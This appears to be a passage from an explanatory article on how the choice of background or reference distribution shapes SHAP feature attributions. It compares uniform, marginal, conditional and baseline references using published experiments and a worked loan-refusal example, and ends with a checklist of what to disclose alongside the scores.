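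Yuan and colleagues measured the variation using records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions and a neural network that predicted whether patients would die in hospital. For each of several sample sizes between 100 and 1,000, they drew 100 background samples and explained the predictions for 13,476 admissions. According to the variance formula, ten times as many rows should cut the variance of the scores to about a tenth. The measured variance fell by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable. For age, it fell from 153 to 11.

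They also ranked the 21 variables by their total absolute scores over all the patients and divided each ranking into quarters. Two rankings from different samples of 100 rows usually put nearly the same variables in each quarter, with an average overlap of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 rows, the overlap was 0.92. The exact order was much less stable, and a stricter score based on which variables were next to each other was 0.43 with 100 rows and 0.64 with 1,000. The top and bottom quarters were more stable than the middle ones. Since these rankings add up the scores of thousands of patients, they probably vary less than the ranking for any one patient.

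*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* looks at individual people. For each of four data sets, the experiments explained the same predictions five times, with a new background sample of 100 rows each time. The table shows how often the feature with the largest absolute score changed, for a neural network designed for tabular data:

| Data set | People for whom the five runs disagreed on the top feature | Pairs of runs that disagreed |
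|---|---|---|
| German credit (16 features) | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes diagnosis (8 features) | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit (10 features) | 67.7% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a data set for predicting which borrowers will fall seriously behind on their payments, the scores changed only slightly between runs. The rankings changed more, probably because many features had small, similar scores. The share of pairs of runs that disagreed on the set of top three features fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600.

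In the German credit data, scores and rankings varied widely for one applicant, to whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Across the five runs, the score for the number of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and the feature ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th. No feature was in the top three in more than three runs. But this applicant was unusual, since the median applicant had three features that each made the top three in at least four runs.

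Some of this variation comes from evaluating only a fraction of the feature subsets, not from the background sample. The German credit data has 16 features and therefore 65,536 subsets, of which the software evaluated at most 1,024. Even when the background included every training row, the top three features still changed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks. In the diabetes data, where the software could evaluate all 256 subsets, using every training row removed essentially all of the disagreement.

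### Sampling error and a different reference distribution

Increasing the size of a background sample brings the scores closer to those of the distribution that the rows come from. It doesn't help if that is the wrong distribution. Zhao and colleagues separate the two errors by writing the total as a sum:

$$\hat\phi_K - \phi_{\text{target}} = \big(\hat\phi_K - \phi_{\text{ref}}\big) + \big(\phi_{\text{ref}} - \phi_{\text{target}}\big)$$

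Here $\hat\phi_K$ is the score computed from $K$ rows, $\phi_{\text{ref}}$ is the score that infinitely many such rows would give, and $\phi_{\text{target}}$ is the score the user wants. Zhao and colleagues take the target to be the exact conditional score, but the same split holds for any target. The first bracket shrinks as $K$ grows, while the second doesn't depend on $K$.

They estimated the first error for models trained on their bike rental and census data by comparing scores from small samples with scores from about 15,000 and 33,000 rows. For uniform, product and marginal averages, the error levelled off at about 1,000 rows. Drawing 10,000 uniform values instead of 1,000 therefore improves the scores little, and any remaining difference from the scores under real data comes from the distribution. Conditional scores estimated with a second model were much more sensitive to sample size,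 and on the census data their error at 10,000 rows was still much higher than the other methods' error.

Repeating a calculation reveals only the first kind of error. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* shows this with K-means, a common way of summarising a large data set by a small number of cluster centres. Explanations computed from 100 cluster centres hardly changed from run to run, but replacing the rows with centres changes the reference distribution. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those obtained with all the training rows in 89% of comparisons. With 100 random rows, which gave less consistent results, they differed in 6%. Exact scores under uniform inputs are an extreme case because they never vary between runs but can still be far from the scores under the data distribution.

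Lee and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider it negligible whether the background comes from the training data or the full data set, as long as both have the same distribution. The real issue, they say, is whether the reference distribution has shifted substantially from the training distribution. They didn't test such shifts, which uniform inputs will often introduce.

### Uniform and real data compared on the same model

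Too few experiments have compared uniform inputs with real data, using the same model and the same explained inputs, to show how often the top feature changes. Studies that use only one of the two can't show this either. *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (2023), for instance, uses uniform inputs on the California Housing data, but with a neural network and 13 yes/no features, so its scores can't be compared with the intervals for the decision tree.

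Merrick and Taly give the clearest numbers. They explained one prediction from each of two five-feature models. In the bike rental example, the distribution made little difference, and temperature and humidity ranked first and second both times. Temperature scored 47 with the marginal expectation and 60 with uniform inputs, humidity scored 7 and 12, and the other three features scored between 1 and 3 in both cases.

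The second model predicts whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. It gave a highly educated person a probability of only about 6%, and the explanation of this result changed completely:

| Reference distribution | Base value | Capital gain | Marital status | Relationship | Education | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Product | 0.19 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
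| Uniform | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

With real data, the main reason for the low prediction is marital status, but with uniform inputs it is almost entirely that the person has no capital gains. The reasons differ because more than 90% of the people in the data have no capital gains, while a value drawn uniformly from the whole range is almost never exactly zero. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because the widest confidence interval was about 0.01 on either side. Correlations between features can't explain it either, because the product distribution ignores them and gives nearly the same scores as the marginal expectation.

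Merrick and Taly also sorted the background rows into five groups by the scores they produced. In one group, which contained 4.4% of the rows, capital gain scored $-0.70$ on average. In the other four, it scored between $-0.01$ and 0.01. The small group therefore accounts for the whole marginal score of $-0.03$ (4.4% of $-0.70$). With uniform inputs, almost every row resembles the rows in that group. The bike example has no feature whose real values are so concentrated at one end of the range, which may be why its scores changed much less.

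Covert and colleagues made a larger comparison using census data, a tree-based model with 12 features, and 256 people. Explanations based on uniform inputs differed greatly from those based on the data, while the product and marginal versions were nearly identical. This agrees with Merrick and Taly's result for one person and suggests that it wasn't due to chance, although both studies used the same census data. Covert and colleagues measured the average distance between the lists of scores, which doesn't show how often the ranking changed.

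They also tested explanations of a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. For 100 images, they removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how much the network's error grew. A higher number means that the explanation was better at finding pixels the network needed. Because the result depends on what replaces the removed pixels, they ran the test in three ways:

| How the test removes pixels | Black baseline | Uniform | Product | Marginal | Conditional (estimated) |
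|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets them to black | 10.3 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Uses a second model that accepts missing pixels and imitates the first | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 1.45 | 3.15 |
| Uses a new model trained with missing pixels | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.78 | 3.73 |

The test that sets pixels to black favours explanations that also set pixels to black, and the other two tests favour conditional scores. Uniform inputs did worse than the product and marginal averages in all three tests. But none of the tests replaced the removed pixels with uniformly random ones, and a test that did so would be the most likely to favour uniform inputs.

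Switching from uniform inputs to marginal averages may change attributions very little when two features carry the same information. Zhao and colleagues gave a census model both hours and minutes worked per week. Over 100 predictions, the uniform, product, marginal and baseline versions all gave credit only to hours. Only the conditional scores, estimated with a second model, divided the credit between the two features, and they did so unequally.

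## Choosing a reference distribution for the question asked

In Merrick and Taly's census example, the main reason for one person's low prediction was marital status when the reference inputs came from real data, but a lack of capital gains when they were drawn uniformly. Both calculations are correct, but they compare the person with different populations, so the choice between them depends on which comparison we want.

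| Reference | Question it suits | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | How does the output depend on the features if every possible input counts equally? | Štrumbelj and Kononenko |
| Product | What if each feature varied on its own, at its usual frequencies? | Quantitative Input Influence |
| Marginal | What happens if we set some inputs and leave the rest as they usually arrive? | Janzing and colleagues |
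| Conditional | What do these features tell us about the output? | Frye and colleagues |
| Baseline | Why this output and not the output for that particular input? | Sundararajan and Najmi |

Most of the dispute is about the marginal and conditional versions, and researchers disagree on which is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, from the same month, says the conditional version has "become standard". The first description fits software better, since recent TreeSHAP releases use the marginal expectation by default.

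### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional scores are right in general. They call marginal scores "true to the model" because these credit only the features the model uses, and conditional scores "true to the data" because these also credit features that carry the same information. The paper has one experiment in favour of each.

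The experiment supporting marginal scores is the loan test, in which hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the mean. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when features were ranked by marginal scores than by conditional scores. This result is less impressive than it looks, because no other ranking could have done better. The model is linear in the log-odds, so ranking features by marginal score is the same as ranking them by the change the test measures. The test does show that applicants who follow conditional scores can end up changing features that barely affect the decision.

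The experiment for conditional scores uses gene activity measured in leukaemia patients. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000 and adding noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they gave some credit to genes that the model had dropped in favour of a correlated one.

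But in the same paper, marginal scores did about as well when the model was an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. A scientist who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model and keep the marginal scores, but a bank can't do that when it has to explain decisions it has already made.

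### The causal argument for marginal averages

Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's real income from the number in the model's income field. Whatever causes what in the world, the number in the field is a cause of the output, because the program computes the output from it. If we set the fields in $S$ by hand and let the others arrive as usual, the expected output is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

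The *do* notation, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, marks values that somebody sets instead of observing. The right-hand side is the marginal expectation. A conditional expectation is what we would expect after *seeing* an income of 90,000, from which we can also infer something about the applicant's age and education.

This is a good argument against using conditional averages to describe how a model uses its inputs, but it isn't a reason to prefer marginal averages to uniform ones. Setting some fields by hand while the others take uniformly random values gives the uniform average, under which unused features also score zero. The reason to prefer marginal averages has to come from an interest in the inputs that the model usually gets.

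*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that marginal scores leave out indirect effects. Suppose a credit model adds one point for every 10,000 of income and ignores education. The average applicant earns 60,000, the average graduate earns 80,000, and we want to explain the score of a graduate who earns 90,000:

| Average | Score of education | Score of income |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 3 |
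| Conditional | 1 | 2 |
| Causal, if education produces the whole income gap | 1 | 2 |
| Causal, if a common cause such as family wealth produces it | 0 | 3 |

When education comes first in the order, learning about the degree raises the expected income by 20,000, or two points. When it comes second, we already know the income, so the degree adds nothing. Education's average over the two orders is one point. If family wealth explains both the degree and the income, giving somebody a degree wouldn't raise their income, so education's causal attribution is zero.

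A person deciding whether to get a degree needs to know about the indirect effect, though Janzing and colleagues could fairly reply that they only set out to explain the model's calculation. Causal scores can include the indirect effect only if somebody supplies the causal relationships between the features, which the data alone often don't reveal.

### The case for conditional averages

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland want $v(S)$ to resemble the model's prediction when we know only the features in $S$. The conditional expectation is the estimate of that prediction with the smallest expected squared error. If we know only that a bank client is 20, a marginal average includes 20-year-olds with 25 years of work experience, so it is a poor estimate of the client's prediction.

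Frye and colleagues call evaluating a model on such combinations a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" and consider it the clearest reason to avoid marginal averages. Their objection is strongest for flexible models such as neural networks. A linear model with known coefficients has predictable outputs even on unusual combinations.

The best objection to conditional scores is that they credit features the model never uses. A refused applicant who corrects an error in such a feature gets the same decision as before. The scores also depend on which features we include in the explanation. In the mortality experiment, adding body mass index to the explanation lowered the scores of the features the model used, although the model hadn't changed.

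Sundararajan and Najmi avoid estimating a distribution by using a single explicit baseline, and they prove a uniqueness theorem for this approach that applies to the model itself. The theorem doesn't determine which baseline to use, and tabular data rarely have an obviously neutral one. For example, an age of zero isn't a reasonable baseline for an applicant, whereas an all-black image may be one for a photograph.

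### Explanations as comparisons

Merrick and Taly express KernelSHAP, Quantitative Input Influence, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method as one formula with different reference distributions, so users can also choose their own. They base their advice on choosing one on norm theory, a psychological account of how people decide what is normal. When people ask why something happened, they usually have a more normal alternative in mind. A student who asks why an essay got a B+ probably wants it compared with essays that got an A−, not with every essay in the class.

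They apply this to a borrower with a high income, to whom a model gave a default risk of 0.28. They assume that the lender accepts 15% of applications, which excludes this borrower. The scores are:

| Compared with | Average risk | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
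| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Merrick and Taly conclude that the usual comparison would mislead us into thinking the last three features were unimportant. They are right about this borrower, but the difference is modest, since the same two features rank first and second in both rows.

The reference makes a bigger difference in SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function*, a demonstration in the software's documentation. It simulates 40,000 people, loosely based on the Titanic, among whom all women and children survive and all adult men die. The model learns this rule from two yes/no features, young and female. For a young boy, who survives, the scores are:

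| Background | Base value | Being young | Not being female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.76 | 0.385 | −0.145 |
| Those who died | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Those who survived | 1 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Young women | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The simulation makes the two features independent and gives each a probability of one half, so "everyone" is close to a uniform distribution. (Exact uniform scores would be 0.375 and −0.125. A background of 100 rows with 24 men and 29 adult women would give the published figures.) The uniform assumption is fine here because it matches the data, but it doesn't suit somebody who asks why the boy lived when others died. Everyone who died was an adult man, so the boy differs from them only in being young, and a comparison with them attributes his survival entirely to his age.

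### One loan refusal, four references

A hypothetical loan decision helps show who would want each comparison. A lender's model adds one point for every 10,000 of income, subtracts one for every 5,000 of debt and adds one for every ten years of age. It approves anyone with at least 6 points. A 25-year-old who earns 40,000 and owes 14,000 gets $4 - 2.8 + 2.5 = 3.7$ points, so the lender refuses the loan.

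Applicants on average earn 50,000, owe 10,000 and are 40 years old. Approved applicants on average earn 65,000, owe 6,000 and are 43. The single baseline is a 25-year-old with the average income and debt of approved applicants. The uniform distribution covers incomes up to 500,000, debts up to 100,000 and ages from 18 to 98. Because the model is linear, only the means matter:

| Reference | Average points | Income | Debt | Age |
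|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 7.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| Approved applicants | 9.6 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −1.8 |
| Baseline of the same age | 7.8 | −2.5 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Uniform | 20.8 | −21.0 | +7.2 | −3.3 |

This applicant has fewer points than the average applicant mainly because of age, but fewer than approved applicants mainly because of income. Approved applicants differ from the rest more in income than in age.

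The baseline of the same age suits an applicant who wants to know what to change, because it leaves out age, the one feature the applicant can't change. But it doesn't give the smallest sufficient change, since matching it would add 4.1 points and the applicant needs only 2.3. It is also wrong for an auditor checking for age discrimination, because age scores zero only when the applicant and the baseline are the same age, here 25. A convenient reference can understate how much a model relies on a feature.

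With uniform inputs, a debt of 14,000 counts in the applicant's favor because it is below 50,000, the midpoint of the assumed range, even though most approved applicants owe less. The applicant's income is also compared with 250,000, a standard that probably no one involved in this decision would ask for.

### References near the average or the decision boundary

Approved applicants include people who passed easily, so comparing the refused applicant with them explains a gap of 5.9 points when 2.3 would have been enough. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) proposes choosing background rows by their predictions. Its main proposal is to explain why an output differs from the model's average by using real rows whose predictions are close to that average. An appendix adapts the idea to decisions by using rows close to the decision boundary. With applicants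 who scored about 6 points as the background, the refused applicant's attributions would add up to about −2.3, which matches the shortfall.

The idea of starting from the boundary predates Hentschel, who credits Izzo and colleagues (2021) with using a single artificial baseline on the boundary and Albini and colleagues (2022) with using sets of generated points near it. Using real rows instead avoids having to generate realistic inputs. It also removes the random draw of a background sample, so repeated runs select the same rows.

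Selecting rows by their predictions can produce an odd reference population. Hentschel's example is the model $(x_1-1)^2 + x_2$ with two independent standard normal features. Its average output is 2, but it outputs 1 when both features are average. Rows with outputs near 2 therefore tend to have a high $x_2$, with a mean of about 0.56. With these rows as the reference, a person with an average $x_2$ gets a score of about −0.56 for it, whereas the full data would give 0.

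If few real rows lie near the boundary, the user has to accept a wider band and a less exact total. Mixing the explained input with background rows can still create impossible combinations of feature values, as with any marginal average. The rows also depend on the model, so retraining it changes the reference. Hentschel tests only the version based on the average prediction. A model with many classes has no single boundary to use, because explaining why an image is a 5 and not a 9 requires different rows from explaining why it is a 5 and not a 4.

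### How people react to different references

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether the choice of reference matters to the people who read the scores. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews, some without any explanation. None of the eight references reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions. The references did affect how clear the explanations seemed and how confident the participants felt:

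| Reference | Odds of rating the explanation clear (average = 1) | Odds of higher confidence (no explanation = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Conditional | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Marginal | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Baseline at the mean | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Rows with a chosen range of outputs | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Baseline of zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 |

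Participants found uniform inputs more confusing than average, which is what we would expect if the scores compare a case with people who don't exist. But references filtered by output, which Merrick and Taly recommend, did even worse. One possible reason is that the study was blinded, so participants didn't know which comparison the scores came from. Scores based on a comparison with accepted applicants aren't much use to readers who don't know who the applicant is being compared with.

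Conditional scores raised confidence the most without making decisions more accurate, which is a risk. This result may partly reflect estimation error, because the study approximated the scores with neural networks for speed. The networks found the correct top feature 63% of the time for conditional scores and 86% for uniform ones.

### When uniform inputs are defensible

Uniform inputs are reasonable when no data are available. For example, an outside tester may be able to query a lender's model without having any customer data. The uniform distribution is then a placeholder, and the tester can try several other product distributions to see which feature rankings stay the same.

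A uniform distribution can suit someone who cares about rare inputs. A hospital checking a model for dangerous mistakes may want an unusual set of symptoms to count as much as a common one. It helps to exclude combinations that doctors know to be impossible.

A uniform distribution is easiest to justify when the claim is about the whole domain. An engineer explaining a logic circuit that must work for every combination of inputs has no reason to favour some combinations over others. Neither does a theorist who is counting accepted inputs, or who needs one example to show that exact scores can mislead.

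For decisions about people, the usual problems are skewed features such as capital gains, correlated features, and codings chosen for convenience, such as age bands. Comparing base values is a quick way to spot problems. In the census example, the base value was more than three times as high under uniform inputs as in the data, so the uniform scores measured a drop from a level that few real people reach. But scores can differ even when base values are similar. In the scholarship example with two exams, the base value was 1 under both distributions, but the exams' shares of the credit differed.

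### What to disclose with the scores

Sarpong and Commey argue that no feature attribution is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For SHAP scores, a reader needs at least the following:

- The comparison: which people or inputs are in the reference, when the data were collected, and any filters.
- The type of average, with the software version and settings. TreeSHAP offers more than one type, and its default has changed.
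- The output explained, such as a probability, its log-odds or a yes/no decision.
- The base value, printed next to the scores.
- The range and coding of every feature, if the reference is uniform.
- The number of background rows, how they were chosen, and how much the scores change when the calculation is repeated.

Repeating the calculation matters most when somebody will act on the top few features. For one refused loan applicant in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, two runs shared none of their top three features. Recording the random seed may not be enough to reproduce such a result, because the seed for sampling feature subsets had no effect in that paper's experiments. For conditional scores averaged over a data set, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two of the main software packages don't provide confidence intervals with established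 guarantees.

The spread of scores across background rows is also worth reporting, because the average can hide a feature's effects. In Merrick and Taly's bike rental example, the effects of the hour nearly cancelled out in the average, but the hour had the largest score in over 60% of the comparisons with individual rows.

A short note to the refused applicant can explain much of this: "You scored 3.7 points and needed 6. The applicants we approved last year scored 9.6 on average. Of the 5.9-point difference between your score and that average, 2.5 points come from your income, 1.8 from your age and 1.6 from your debt."
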